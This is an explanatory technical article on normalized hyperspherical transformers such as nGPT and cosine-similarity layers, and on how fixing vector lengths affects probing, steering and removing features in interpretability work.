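# Normalized hyperspherical transformers and their effects on interpretability and steering

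## Background: vectors, lengths and angles inside a transformer

Transformers, the neural networks behind most modern language models, compute with vectors, which are long lists of numbers. Like an arrow, a vector has a length and a direction, and in an ordinary transformer both can vary. A normalized transformer is a language model that fixes the length of all its internal vectors at one, so only their direction can change. These vectors lie on the unit hypersphere, the set of all vectors of length one in a space of many dimensions. *nGPT* (Loshchilov, Hsieh and colleagues, 2024) introduced the main example, which constrains the model's weights as well as its activity. *Sphere Retraction Normalizations* (Zhang, Su and colleagues, 2026) describes a milder design that holds only the activity at a constant length.

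Normalization also matters to interpretability researchers, because much of their work treats a concept as a direction in the model's vector space, and differences in vector length mostly complicate that work.

### From tokens to logits

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a learned vector for each one, called its embedding. This embedding is the token's first hidden state, which then passes through a stack of layers. Each layer has two blocks, an attention block followed by a small feed-forward network called an MLP (multilayer perceptron). Each block reads the hidden state, computes an output from it and adds that output back. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls the running total the residual stream and describes it as a communication channel. At any depth, the residual stream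 equals the original embedding plus the outputs of all blocks so far, and each block's output stays there unless a later block adds its negative.

Attention moves information between tokens. The block computes a query, a key and a value from each hidden state. It compares each token's query with the keys of the tokens before it to get scores, turns the scores into weights that add up to one, and uses the weights to mix the corresponding values. The MLP processes each token separately. It multiplies the hidden state by a weight matrix, applies a nonlinear function and multiplies the result by a second matrix. Each entry of the first product measures how the hidden state compares with one learned weight vector, so much of a transformer's computation consists of comparing vectors.

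After the last layer, the model compares the final hidden state with an output embedding for every token in its vocabulary. Each comparison gives one number, the token's logit. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing each result by the sum of all the results. Elhage and colleagues point out that a model with no layers, which goes straight from embedding to logits, can learn only which token tends to follow which, such as "Obama" after "Barack".

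### Length, dot product and cosine similarity

The length, or norm, of a vector is the square root of the sum of its squared entries, so (3, 4) has length 5. Transformers compare two vectors using their dot product, which multiplies them entry by entry and adds up the results. Cosine similarity is the dot product divided by both lengths, so it depends only on the angle between the vectors. It is 1 when they point in the same direction, 0 when they are at right angles, and −1 when they point in opposite directions.

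Suppose the final hidden state is h = (3, 4), and two tokens have the output embeddings u = (0.8, 0.6) and w = (1.6, 1.2). The vector w points in the same direction as u and is twice as long.

| Vector | Length | Dot product with h | Cosine similarity with h |
|---|---|---|---|
| u | 1 | 4.8 | 0.96 |
| w | 2 | 9.6 | 0.96 |

If these were the only two tokens, softmax would give the second more than 99% of the probability, although it is no closer in angle. Loshchilov and colleagues argue that the dot product can be an inaccurate estimate of similarity when embedding lengths are unconstrained. One could reply that the model uses length to set how much a given match in direction raises a token's score. This example alone does not show which description is better.

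### Normalization layers, and why lengths vary anyway

Repeated addition and multiplication can make the numbers in a network too large or too small. *Layer Normalization* (Ba, Kiros and Hinton, 2016) dealt mainly with this problem in recurrent networks, which process a sequence one step at a time. The inputs to the neurons in these networks tend to grow or shrink at every step, and the gradients, which training uses to adjust the weights, explode or vanish with them. LayerNorm subtracts the mean of a vector's entries and divides by their standard deviation, so doubling the vector leaves the output unchanged. It then multiplies each entry by a learned gain and adds a learned bias.

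*Geometric Interpretation of Layer Normalization and a Comparative Analysis with RMSNorm* (Gupta, Ozdemir and Anumanchipalli, 2024) explains these steps geometrically. Subtracting the mean removes the part of the vector along (1, 1, …, 1). The division then scales the remaining vector to length √d, where d is the number of dimensions.

Zhang and Sennrich (2019), in *Root Mean Square Layer Normalization*, dropped the mean subtraction and kept the rescaling:

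RMSNorm(x) = g ⊙ x / RMS(x), where RMS(x) = √((x₁² + … + x_d²) / d)

Here g is the gain, and ⊙ means multiplication entry by entry. For (3, 4), the root mean square is about 3.54, and the result before the gain is about (0.85, 1.13). The vector (30, 40) gives the same result. Zhang and Sennrich found that RMSNorm gave quality comparable to LayerNorm's and cut running time by 7% to 64%, depending on the model. RMSNorm has since become the usual choice. *Bug or Feature²* (2026) lists Llama, Mistral, Gemma, Qwen and DeepSeek among the families that use it. Omitting the mean subtraction seems to make little difference, since Gupta and colleagues found that hidden states in both LayerNorm and RMSNorm models have, on average, no component along (1, 1, …, 1), the direction that the subtraction removes.

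An ordinary transformer puts its vectors on a sphere, of radius √d, only at the entrance to each block. The gain then stretches the sphere unevenly. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) show in *Negligible in Size, Significant in Effect* that this stretching adds nothing to what such a model can express, because the weight matrix that follows could absorb it. But it does help training. When they removed the gains from a small Llama model with 0.12 billion parameters, its final loss (the prediction error that training minimizes) rose by about 0.028, or by about 0.015 after they retuned the learning rate.

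It also matters where the normalization sits. The original transformer normalized the residual stream itself, after each addition. Xiong, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *On Layer Normalization in the Transformer Architecture*, proved that this makes the gradients near the output large at the start of training, so that training has to begin with very small steps, the so-called warm-up. Without warm-up, their German-to-English translation model scored 8.45 on BLEU, a standard measure of translation quality, against about 34 with it. Moving the normalization inside the blocks removed the need for warm-up. That arrangement, known as pre-norm, is the one meant here by an ordinary transformer:

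h ← h + Attention(RMSNorm(h))

h ← h + MLP(RMSNorm(h))

One more normalization follows the last layer, just before the logits.

Recent work casts doubt on whether transformers strictly need normalization layers. In *Transformers without Normalization*, Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2025) replaced these layers with a squashing function, tanh(αx), applied to each entry separately, and matched or exceeded the performance of the normalized models. *Stronger Normalization-Free Transformers* (2025) reports a related function that outperforms both LayerNorm and RMSNorm on images, speech and DNA sequences. Transformers do still seem to need some limit on extreme values, which normalization layers usually provide.

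The two update formulas show why lengths still vary in a pre-norm model. Each block reads a normalized copy of h, but its output is added to the unnormalized h. Figliolia and Millidge (2026), in *Scaling Adaptive Depth with Norm-Agnostic Residual Networks*, explain that even an update at right angles to the residual stream lengthens it. If the stream starts at length 1 and receives n such updates of length 1, its length becomes √(1 + n), which is 9 after 80 updates. Updates that point partly along the stream lengthen it faster, and early in training the growth can be nearly proportional to depth. In one of their comparisons, the baseline's residual stream grew to about 120 times the length of the stream in a model built to limit that growth. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) identifies the same problem and addresses it by dividing the stream by the square root of the number of blocks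 that have contributed.

The length of the hidden state also differs between tokens. The blocks have almost no access to it, because the normalized copy they read leaves it out, but the longer the hidden state is, the less a given update turns it. An update of length 1 at right angles to the hidden state turns (3, 4) by about 11 degrees and (30, 40) by about 1 degree. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026) describes the size of the residual stream as "close to free in the forward direction", and the final normalization removes it before the model computes its logits. In an ordinary transformer, the length of a hidden state therefore affects the output mainly through how far later blocks can still rotate it.

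### Concepts as directions

The linear representation hypothesis holds that a network represents concepts as directions. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, trace its appeal to word embeddings, where the step from "king" to "queen" is roughly the same vector as the step from "man" to "woman". A feature direction is a direction whose presence in a hidden state indicates a concept. The strong version of the hypothesis, that every feature is a direction, has known counterexamples, such as the circle in which some language models arrange the days of the week. There is plenty of support for the weak version, that some features are directions, but each supporting result covers one concept in one model at one layer.

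"Linear" also covers several claims, which *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) separates: a simple classifier can read the concept from the hidden state, moving the hidden state along a direction changes the output, and the whole hidden state is a weighted sum of such directions. In that sum, each concept has a direction and an amount. Normalizing the whole vector keeps the proportions between the amounts but discards their overall size, so claiming that the vector's direction carries the meaning amounts to claiming that the overall size carries little of it.

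A model has far more concepts to represent than it has dimensions. The usual explanation for how it fits them in is superposition, in which features share dimensions because their directions overlap. In *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) write the hidden state as h = f₁w₁ + f₂w₂ + …, where each w is a feature direction and each f is the amount of that feature present. Two dimensions have room for only two directions at right angles. If three directions are spaced 120 degrees apart, each pair has a cosine of −0.5, so reading along one direction also picks up half of each of the others, with the sign reversed. This is called interference. It does little harm as long as features are sparse, meaning few are present at once, and the readout can ignore small values. Elhage and colleagues estimate that the layers before the middle of a 50-layer transformer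 contain about 100 times as many neurons as the residual stream has dimensions, so the demand for space is considerable.

### Locating, steering and removing a feature

Three practical tasks follow from treating concepts as directions, and they are the ones on which to judge a normalized transformer.

A researcher who already has a concept in mind can locate its feature by training a linear probe. Training fits a vector p and an offset b to hidden states h from texts with and without the concept, so that p·h + b is positive for one group and negative for the other. The probe's accuracy depends heavily on the choice of concept. Lee and colleagues describe a model trained on the board game Othello, where probes for black and white stones reached only 62% to 75% accuracy, while probes for "my stone" and "your stone" reached 99% at the fourth of seven layers. Even an accurate probe shows only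 that the hidden states contain the information. Shi and colleagues rank probing low on their scale of evidence because showing that the network uses a feature requires an intervention.

A sparse autoencoder is a small, separate network that learns a large dictionary of directions without researchers choosing a concept in advance. It rebuilds each hidden state as a weighted sum of a few of these directions, and training rewards it for rebuilding accurately and using few directions. Researchers then look at the texts that activate a direction and try to name it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) recount in *Understanding AI from the Inside* that the method worked on models with billions of parameters by mid-2024. However, Shi and colleagues cite autoencoders whose directions had barely moved from their random starting points but which still scored close to fully trained ones on several standard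 evaluations. *High-Dimensional Random Projection for Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) adds that sparse autoencoders can often underperform simpler linear methods.

Steering means changing hidden states while the model runs, to strengthen or weaken a concept in its output. In its basic form one adds a multiple of the feature direction v:

h′ = h + αv

The number α sets the strength, and a negative α weakens the concept. Lee and colleagues describe the best-known example, in which strengthening a "Golden Gate Bridge" feature in Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet shifted the model's answers toward the bridge. Researchers often estimate v from contrasting sets of texts. Because of superposition, an estimate from limited data may pick up other features that happen to occur alongside the intended one, according to *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026).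 The strength is also hard to choose. In the experiments in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, the effects were roughly linear for small values of α and tapered off beyond them. A long hidden state also turns less than a short one, so the same α can mean a large rotation for one token and a negligible one for the next.

Removal subtracts whatever part of the hidden state lies along the feature direction. If v has length one, the formula is

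h′ = h − (h·v)v

*Geometry and Dynamics of LayerNorm* (2024) shows that LayerNorm's mean subtraction is the same projection, removing a vector's component along (1, 1, …, 1). Suppression applies this kind of projection to hidden states while the model runs. Weight ablation permanently sets to zero the weights that write and read a chosen dimension.

In the earlier example, removing the direction u = (0.8, 0.6) from h = (3, 4) leaves (−0.84, 1.12). The cosine with u is now 0, as intended, but the length has fallen from 5 to 1.4. The next block normalizes its input, so the drop in length doesn't affect that block. However, every later update turns the shortened state much further than it would have turned the original. If other features overlap with u, the removal also takes out part of them.

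In an ordinary transformer, the length of the hidden state affects a probe's score, how strongly a steering vector acts and what happens after a concept is removed, even though all three methods rest on the hypothesis that direction encodes the concept. If direction does carry the meaning, does fixing the length make features easier to locate, steer and remove? And what does a model lose when its vectors can no longer change length?

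## How nGPT and cosine-similarity layers work

Several years before nGPT, researchers built layers that compare vectors by angle, mainly to recognize images and faces. They wanted stable training and higher accuracy, and interpretability played little part. Cosines lie between −1 and 1, but the functions that receive them often need larger inputs, which was a problem for these earlier designs and is also one for nGPT.

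### Early layers that compare by angle

A neuron in an ordinary network computes the dot product of its weight vector w and its input x. This equals |w||x| cos θ, where θ is the angle between the vectors, and it has no upper limit because the lengths |w| and |x| have none. Luo, Zhan and colleagues (2017) argued in *Cosine Normalization* that large variation in the dot product slows training and makes a network sensitive to changes in its input, so they replaced it with cos θ.

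ReLU, a common nonlinear function, sets negative numbers to zero and leaves positive ones alone, so a simple ReLU network passes any rescaling of its input on to its last layer. For an image of a handwritten digit, the final softmax might receive (1, 2) and return probabilities of about 0.27 and 0.73. Multiplying the pixel values by ten changes the softmax's input to (10, 20) and raises the larger probability to nearly 1, although the image shows the same digit. Cosines stay the same under such a rescaling. In tests on images and text, Luo and colleagues' cosine networks made fewer errors than networks with batch, weight or layer normalization. The cosine networks could apply ReLU directly to the cosine but had to rescale it before applying other functions, including softmax.

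*Deep Hyperspherical Learning* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) applied the idea to every layer of an image network. Such networks slide small weight vectors, called filters, across an image and take a dot product at each position. The paper replaced the dot product with a function of the angle alone, such as the cosine or a straight line that falls from 1 at 0 degrees to −1 at 180 degrees. The motivation came partly from Fourier transforms, which split an image into waves, each with a magnitude and a phase. Randomizing the magnitudes leaves an image recognizable, but randomizing the phases generally doesn't. This is only an analogy, since a wave's phase is not the angle between a filter and a patch of the image.

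Liu and colleagues' mathematical argument for cosines is more direct. Suppose a layer multiplies two matrices, U and V. Multiplying U by 10 and dividing V by 10 leaves the product unchanged but distorts the loss surface, which is the loss as a function of the weights. Liu and colleagues proved, for a single linear layer, that rescaling by a factor c worsens the surface's condition number at least in proportion to c². The condition number is the ratio between the steepest and the shallowest curvature. When it is large, a training step small enough for the steep direction makes hardly any progress along the shallow one. Rescaling has no effect on cosines, so using them removes this source of distortion. Because filter length no longer mattered, they also dropped weight decay, the usual practice of shrinking all weights slightly at every training step.

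Face recognition systems commonly decide whether two photographs show the same person by taking the cosine between their feature vectors. In 2017, *NormFace* proposed training on cosines as well, giving unit length to each photograph's feature vector and to the weight vector that represents each person. Accuracy on a standard test rose by 0.2% to 0.4% for models that already scored above 98%. But this training fails unless the cosines are rescaled. The survey *Deep Face Recognition* (2018) recounts NormFace's proof that unit features and unit weights otherwise keep the softmax loss very high.

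A common training set for faces contains 10,575 people. Even in the best imaginable case, where the right person has a cosine of 1 and everyone else has −1, the softmax gives the right person a probability of only e / (e + 10,574/e), or about 0.07%. The remedy is to multiply every cosine by a number s before the softmax. NormFace learned s during training, while Wang, Liu and colleagues (2018) fixed it at 30 in *Additive Margin Softmax for Face Verification*. According to *CosFace* (2018), training may not converge if s is too small.

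Wang, Liu and colleagues also report that the length of a face's feature vector correlates strongly with the quality of the photograph, which suggests that length is not just noise. In one pair of otherwise equal models, normalizing the features raised identification from 70.7% to 72.5% on a test with many poor images, but lowered it from 87.6% to 84.8% on a test with better images. Both models compared faces by cosine at test time, so the difference must come from training. Their explanation is that normalization gives larger gradients to short feature vectors, so bad photographs have more influence on training.

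Wang and Isola (2020), in *Understanding Contrastive Representation Learning through Alignment and Uniformity on the Hypersphere*, asked how points on a sphere should be arranged. They studied contrastive learning, which trains an encoder to give similar unit vectors to two altered copies of one image, such as two crops, and dissimilar vectors to different images. They measured two properties of the encoder f:

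- Alignment is the average distance between f(x) and f(y) for matching pairs, raised to a chosen power. Lower is better.
- Uniformity is the logarithm of the average of exp(−t‖f(x) − f(y)‖²) over random pairs, where t is a positive constant. It is lowest when the points spread evenly over the sphere.

Wang and Isola proved that the contrastive loss rewards both properties as the number of dissimilar images grows without limit. On a finite set of images, the properties conflict, and no encoder can achieve both perfectly. In this work, only the encoder's final output must have unit length, while its weights and intermediate states can have any length.

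On a sphere, a linear probe can isolate a compact cluster of points, which helps in locating features. Points h within a certain angle of a center c form a cap, and the test c·h > b, for a suitable number b, selects exactly that cap. In unrestricted space, other points can surround a compact group so that no flat cut isolates it. The guarantee on the sphere requires the points to form a cluster, and placing them on a sphere does not ensure that they do.

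### Query-key normalization

*Query-Key Normalization for Transformers* (Henry, Dachapally et al., 2020) introduced cosine similarity into attention. Softmax depends only on the differences between scores, so the scores 760, 752 and 750 produce the same attention weights as 12, 4 and 2. In both cases the first token receives 99.96% of the weight, even though 760 and 752 differ by only about 1%. Henry and colleagues suspected that unbounded dot products make attention concentrate on a single token too easily.

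They therefore rescale each query and each key to length one. They do this separately in each attention head, one of several parallel copies of the attention computation with its own smaller queries and keys. The weights become

softmax(g · cos(q, k))

where g is a learned number. It replaces the usual division by √d_k, where d_k is the number of dimensions of a query or key. The starting value of g is log₂(L² − L), with L close to the length of the longest training sentences, so L = 75 gives about 12.4. On five translation tasks with little training data, the method scored on average 0.928 BLEU above the previous best system. That comparison changed two things at once, because Henry and colleagues also swapped the older system's normalization layers for LayerNorm.

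Query-key normalization has since become common in large language models, usually with RMSNorm in place of exact unit length. *Large Language Models without QK-Normalization* (Tao, Qiao and colleagues, 2026) names OLMo 3 and Qwen 3 as examples. The main purpose of the method now is to stop attention scores from growing during training until the softmax saturates. The paper also explains that normalization removes the effects of query and key length on attention. In an ordinary transformer, q·k = |q||k| cos θ, so a longer query multiplies all of a token's scores and makes its attention more selective. A longer key multiplies the scores that all other tokens assign to that token, so key length controls how strongly the token influences them.

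To test whether models use key length, Tao and colleagues shuffled the lengths between texts while keeping each key's direction. The loss rose by 0.188 in a 190-million-parameter model with ordinary attention, but by only 0.00012 in its counterpart with query-key normalization. Ordinary attention therefore uses key length, but a model may not need it. At 7 billion parameters, the validation loss was 2.89 with ordinary attention and 2.90 with query-key normalization, and at 190 million the normalized model was better, at 4.10 against 4.19. Models trained with normalization seem to find other ways to do what key length does in ordinary attention. Key length may still help slightly, since Tao and colleagues' alternative, which encodes it in a bounded pattern of sines and cosines, reached 2.86 at the larger size.

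### Unit vectors throughout the model

nGPT extends the constraint from queries and keys to the rest of the transformer. Loshchilov and colleagues presented it chiefly as a way to train faster, with 4 to 20 times fewer steps in their experiments, although they also argue that it makes a model's internals easier to read.

Each weight matrix in nGPT's attention and MLP blocks is a stack of vectors with d_model entries, the same size as the hidden state. After every training step, nGPT rescales each of these vectors to length one, along with the input and output embeddings of every token. Loshchilov had earlier tried controlling the lengths of whole matrices, or of all the parameters together, but this left the attention matrices poorly conditioned. Normalizing the individual vectors improved the conditioning.

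In the matrices that read from the residual stream, each vector's dot product with the hidden state is the cosine of the angle between them, because both have length one. In the matrices that write to the residual stream, each vector is a direction that the block can add, so the block's raw output is a weighted sum of unit vectors. Researchers can therefore study the direction an MLP unit writes in separately from how strongly it writes.

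With these weights in place, one layer of nGPT runs through five steps:

1. The attention block reads the hidden state h directly. Because h already has length one, no RMSNorm comes before the block.
2. The block computes queries, keys and values. It normalizes the queries and keys, multiplies them by a scaling vector, and multiplies each query-key dot product by √d_k. The rest of attention works as usual, and an output matrix maps the mixed values back to d_model dimensions.
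3. The model rescales this output to length one and calls it h_A.
4. It moves the hidden state part of the way toward h_A and returns it to the sphere: h ← Norm(h + α_A(h_A − h)).
5. The MLP block reads the new h and produces a unit vector h_M, and the model repeats the move: h ← Norm(h + α_M(h_M − h)).

Norm(x) means x divided by its length, with no learned gain. The vectors α_A and α_M are the eigen learning rates. Each has d_model learned, nonnegative entries and multiplies the difference entry by entry. An entry of 0 leaves that coordinate of h unchanged before the final rescaling, and an entry of 1 replaces it with the block's value. The entries start at about 0.05 when training begins.

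nGPT removes the separate RMSNorm layers, including the last one before the logits, and Loshchilov and colleagues describe this as removing all normalization layers. But each nGPT layer normalizes six times, counting the queries and keys, compared with twice in their ordinary baseline.

### One update with numbers

Take a hidden state with two dimensions, h = (1, 0), and suppose that attention returns h_A = (0.6, 0.8). The angle between them is 53.1 degrees. With both entries of α_A equal to 0.25, the update gives

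h + 0.25(h_A − h) = (1, 0) + 0.25(−0.4, 0.8) = (0.9, 0.2)

This vector has length 0.92, so it lies inside the circle. Dividing by the length puts it back on the circle at (0.976, 0.217), and the hidden state has turned by 12.5 degrees.

The exact way to go a quarter of the distance along the circle is spherical linear interpolation, or SLERP. For two unit vectors a and b at an angle θ, the formula is

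SLERP(a, b; α) = [sin((1 − α)θ) a + sin(αθ) b] / sin θ

Here SLERP would turn h by a quarter of 53.1 degrees, or 13.3 degrees. nGPT's update instead moves h part of the way along the straight line to h_A, then projects the result back onto the sphere. The two methods differ more as the angle between h and h_A grows. At a right angle, nGPT's update would turn h by 18.4 degrees instead of 22.5. The difference seems to matter little in practice. When Loshchilov and colleagues used exact SLERP in a model with half a billion parameters, the validation loss fell by only 0.08%.

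The comparison with SLERP holds only when all entries of α are equal. Take h = (1, 0, 0), h_A = (0, 0.6, 0.8) and α = (0.2, 0.5, 0.2). The update gives (0.8, 0.3, 0.16), or (0.92, 0.35, 0.18) after normalization. The second coordinate is now larger than the third, although it is smaller in h_A, so the hidden state has left the shortest path on the sphere between h and h_A. Unequal eigen learning rates make the update depend on the coordinate axes, even though the sphere itself has no preferred axes. If a feature direction spreads over many coordinates, its components can therefore be updated at different rates.

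### The update as an optimization step

Loshchilov and colleagues interpret the same equation as an optimization step. If we treat g = h − h_A as a gradient, the hidden state moves against g with a separate step size for each coordinate. Some optimization algorithms similarly use a matrix to stretch or shrink the gradient in different directions, and α corresponds to the diagonal of such a matrix. The final Norm returns the hidden state to the sphere after the step, an operation called a retraction in the theory of optimization on curved surfaces. Under this interpretation, the hidden state starts at the embedding of the current token and moves toward a point that best predicts the next token.

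Strict optimization on a sphere would first remove the part of g that points straight into or out of the sphere. In the two-dimensional example, this changes the turn from 12.5 to 11.3 degrees. Loshchilov and colleagues found that this correction had a negligible effect and left it out.

The algebra is correct, but describing the update as optimization implies more about the model's behavior than the algebra establishes. The vector h − h_A is the gradient of half the squared distance between h and h_A, with h_A held fixed, not the gradient of the model's prediction error, which depends on a next token that the model has not yet received. Each block computes a new target, and the equations don't guarantee that successive targets approach the right token. Whether hidden states in trained models move steadily toward that token has to be tested empirically.

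In nGPT, how far an update turns the hidden state h depends only on the directions of h and the block's output, and on α, which is the same for every token. In an ordinary transformer, it also depends on the lengths of the vectors.

An ordinary transformer block can leave the hidden state almost unchanged by outputting a vector close to zero. An nGPT block can't do this because its output is normalized. The raw outputs (0.006, 0.008) and (6, 8) both become (0.6, 0.8) and produce the same update. To leave the hidden state h unchanged, the block must return a vector that points along h or differs from it only in coordinates where α is close to zero. The strength of an update therefore can't be set independently of its direction, as it can when one multiplies an ordinary block's output by a number.

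Normalization also makes α itself interpretable. Loshchilov and colleagues contrast nGPT with ReZero, an earlier method that multiplies each block's output by a learned number before adding it to the residual stream. In ReZero, doubling that number and halving the block's output weights gives exactly the same model, so the number alone doesn't indicate how much the block matters. nGPT normalizes the output before applying α, so rescaling the weights can't offset a change in α.

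In nGPT, the residual stream is closer to a running average than a running total. Each update multiplies the old state by 1 − α before rescaling, so early contributions fade. Suppose that every α is 0.2 and every block output is at right angles to everything before it. After 48 updates, enough for 24 layers, the hidden state has a component of 0.24 along the latest output, 0.06 along the first output and 0.23 along the original embedding. In an ordinary transformer, if the embedding and all the updates had equal length and were at right angles, each of these components would be 0.14. Real values of α differ, and real blocks can write an earlier direction again, but splitting an nGPT hidden state into contributions from its layers still requires accounting for this fading.

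### Why nGPT needs scaling vectors

The dot product of two unit vectors lies between −1 and 1, and in many dimensions it is usually close to 0. nGPT therefore uses scaling vectors at three places where a nonlinear function needs a wider range of inputs.

Dot products of unit vectors are too small for attention to focus sharply, which is the problem Henry and colleagues solved with g. Ordinary attention is scaled for queries and keys whose entries have a typical size of 1. With d_k = 64, the dot product of two unrelated vectors then has a typical size of √64 = 8, and dividing by 8 brings it back to about 1. For unit vectors the typical dot product is 1/8, so nGPT multiplies by 8 instead. Without this factor, the best possible match could receive only e² ≈ 7.4 times the weight of the worst. With it, the ratio can reach e¹⁶, or almost nine million. The scaling vector s_qk then adjusts each coordinate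 of both the query and the key, so its entries are squared in the dot product. All tokens share s_qk, so nGPT, like other models with query-key normalization, largely loses the ability to vary how sharply each token attends through the length of its query.

Loshchilov and colleagues found that normalizing the queries and keys is optional. The hidden states and weights already have unit length, which keeps the lengths of the queries and keys comparable, and skipping the extra step raised the validation loss by only 0.12%. But the model then performed worse on texts longer than those it was trained on.

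The MLP shows most clearly what goes wrong without rescaling. nGPT uses a gated MLP, which multiplies the hidden state by two matrices and gets two lists of numbers, u and r. It passes r through a function called SiLU and multiplies the result by u, entry by entry:

output = u ⊙ SiLU(r), where SiLU(x) = x / (1 + e^(−x))

For large positive x, SiLU returns almost x, and for large negative x almost 0, so it works as a soft switch. Close to 0, however, it is nearly the straight line x/2. Since u and r are lists of cosines, their entries are small. In d dimensions, two random unit vectors have a cosine with an average absolute value of about 0.8/√d, which is 0.025 for d = 1,024. nGPT multiplies r by √d_model, here 32, and the values rise to about 0.8:

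| Cosine | SiLU of the cosine | x/2 for comparison | Cosine times 32 | SiLU after rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.025 | 0.0127 | 0.0125 | 0.8 | 0.55 |
| −0.025 | −0.0123 | −0.0125 | −0.8 | −0.25 |

Without rescaling, SiLU would scale positive and negative inputs by almost the same factor, so it could not turn a unit off. The block would still be nonlinear because it multiplies u by r. After rescaling, a typical positive input produces an output more than twice as large in magnitude as a negative input of the same size. Learned scaling vectors for u and r then adjust each unit separately. Doubling every entry of u would have no effect, because the model normalizes the block's output.

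The effect of rescaling depends on the activation function. *Training nGPT* (Loshchilov and Ginsburg, 2026) extends the design to newer architectures, some of which use squared ReLU in the MLP. Squared ReLU outputs 0 for negative inputs at any scale, so rescaling changes the size of its output but not which units are active.

nGPT's output layer has the same problem as the face classifiers, but with more classes. Its logits are the cosines between the final hidden state and the output embeddings. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, even a cosine of 1 for the right token and −1 for all the others would give the right token a probability of only 0.023%. nGPT therefore multiplies each token's logit by a learned scale, stored in a vector s_z. If the right token has a cosine of 0.6 and every other token has a cosine of 0, a scale of 10 gives the right token a probability of about 1.2%, and a scale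 of 30 gives it 99.95%.

Adam, the usual training algorithm, moves each parameter by roughly the learning rate at every step, regardless of the parameter's size. With a learning rate of 0.001, a parameter needs about 10 steps to double from 0.01 but about 1,000 to double from 1. A scaling value of 1 would therefore change much more slowly, in proportion to its size, than the entries of a unit vector in 1,024 dimensions, which are typically about 0.03. To compensate, the original nGPT stores most scaling values as smaller numbers and multiplies them back up whenever the model runs.

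### How much the constraint takes away

Scaling vectors put some magnitude back, and the difference between how nGPT and ordinary transformer blocks read the residual stream is smaller than it looks. In an ordinary transformer, RMSNorm sets the copy of h that each block reads to length √d, up to the gain. Each entry of the block's first matrix product is therefore a cosine, as in nGPT, multiplied by a number that depends on the weights and not on the token. nGPT's MLP stores that number in a scaling vector instead of in the length of a weight vector.

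Loshchilov and Ginsburg make the same point about the logits. In an ordinary transformer, the length of each token's output embedding scales that token's logit, as its entry of s_z does in nGPT. If a token's embedding is twice as long, nGPT can reproduce the effect by doubling that token's entry of s_z. So nGPT moves the influence of length into a separate list of numbers that a researcher can read, and direction alone still doesn't determine which token gets the highest logit.

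Most of these numbers can be removed. In a model with half a billion parameters, Loshchilov and colleagues fixed the scaling vectors for attention and the MLP at 1 and kept a single learned number for all logits, which raised the validation loss by 0.40%. That version comes much closer to working by angle alone, and it shows that the separate scales are helpful but not essential, at least at this size.

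The remaining restrictions are mostly in the residual stream. Hidden states cannot grow in norm, block outputs cannot differ in magnitude, and a token cannot have a longer vector that makes its direction harder to change than its neighbors'. An ordinary transformer allows all three, and none of nGPT's scaling vectors restores them for individual tokens.

Resetting every weight vector to length one also makes weight decay unnecessary. In ordinary training, the effect of a step depends on the length of the weight vector it changes, and weight decay indirectly influences that length. When the length is fixed, the learning rate more directly determines how far each vector turns.

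That benefit does not require an nGPT. A family of training methods from 2026 constrains the weights and leaves the hidden states alone. Wen, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them II*, hold the Frobenius norm of each weight matrix constant, which is its length when one reads all its entries as a single long vector. After a step of size η in the direction G, the method rescales the matrix W to a constant length C, in the formula given by *Rethinking Language Model Scaling under Transferable Hypersphere Optimization* (2026):

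W ← C (W − ηG) / ‖W − ηG‖

*Quantization-Aware Pre-Training with Constrained Empirical Weight Distribution* (2026) describes other versions that fix the spectral norm, the largest factor by which a matrix can stretch a vector. Both constraints are much looser than nGPT's because they place each whole matrix on a sphere, not each weight vector. For example, a matrix with the rows (5, 0) and (0, 5) has the same Frobenius norm as one with the rows (1, 0) and (0, 7). Individual weight vectors can therefore still differ in length, so a dot product with one of them is not a cosine.

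The table compares the four designs, using the Frobenius version of the third. A model can also combine designs, for example by using both query-key normalization and constrained weight matrices.

| | Ordinary transformer | With query-key normalization | Sphere-constrained weights only | nGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden state in the residual stream | Free length | Free length | Free length | Length 1 |
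| What a block reads | Copy of length √d, then a learned gain | Same | Same | The hidden state itself |
| Block output before the update | Free length | Free length | Free length | Length 1 |
| Queries and keys | Free length | Fixed length, then a learned scale or gain | Free length | Length 1, then a scaling vector |
| Attention and MLP weights | Free | Free | One fixed norm per matrix | Length 1 for every vector |
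| Input embeddings | Free length | Free length | Free length | Length 1 |
| Output embeddings | Free length | Free length | One fixed norm for the whole matrix | Length 1 for every token |
| Size of an update | Lengths of hidden state and block output | Same | Same | Eigen learning rates and angle |
| Weight decay | Usual | Usual | None on constrained matrices | None |

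## What the geometry implies for locating, steering and removing features

nGPT's update rule is simple enough that one can work out on paper what should happen when a researcher looks for a feature, strengthens it or removes it. The results are predictions. The algebra is exact, but some of it assumes things about the outputs of attention and MLP blocks that may not hold in a trained model.

### Locating a feature on a sphere

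A researcher can check whether a weight vector points along a candidate feature direction v by comparing their cosine with the values expected by chance. Two random unit vectors in 1,024 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.025 or −0.025, so a cosine of 0.2 is very unlikely to be chance. A search through many vectors needs a higher threshold, because the best match among 32,000 random vectors would have a cosine of about 0.13 with v by chance.

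In nGPT, these baselines apply directly to the dot products between hidden states and weights. They also hold for directions in any other model, because a researcher studying an ordinary transformer can divide the dot products by the vectors' lengths. Random directions are nearly at right angles because the space has many dimensions, whether or not the vectors are normalized.

A fixed length makes linear probes a little easier to interpret, because whether a state passes the threshold then depends only on its angle to the probe vector. In an ordinary transformer, two states with the same cosine of 0.2 to a unit probe vector but with lengths 10 and 50 get scores of 2 and 10, so the same threshold could accept one and reject the other. Normalizing the states before training the probe solves this problem and seems to reduce performance only slightly. *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering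 through Angle-Norm Decomposition* (Aparin and Gaintseva, 2026) found that probes on normalized states did almost as well as probes on raw states in seven ordinary models.

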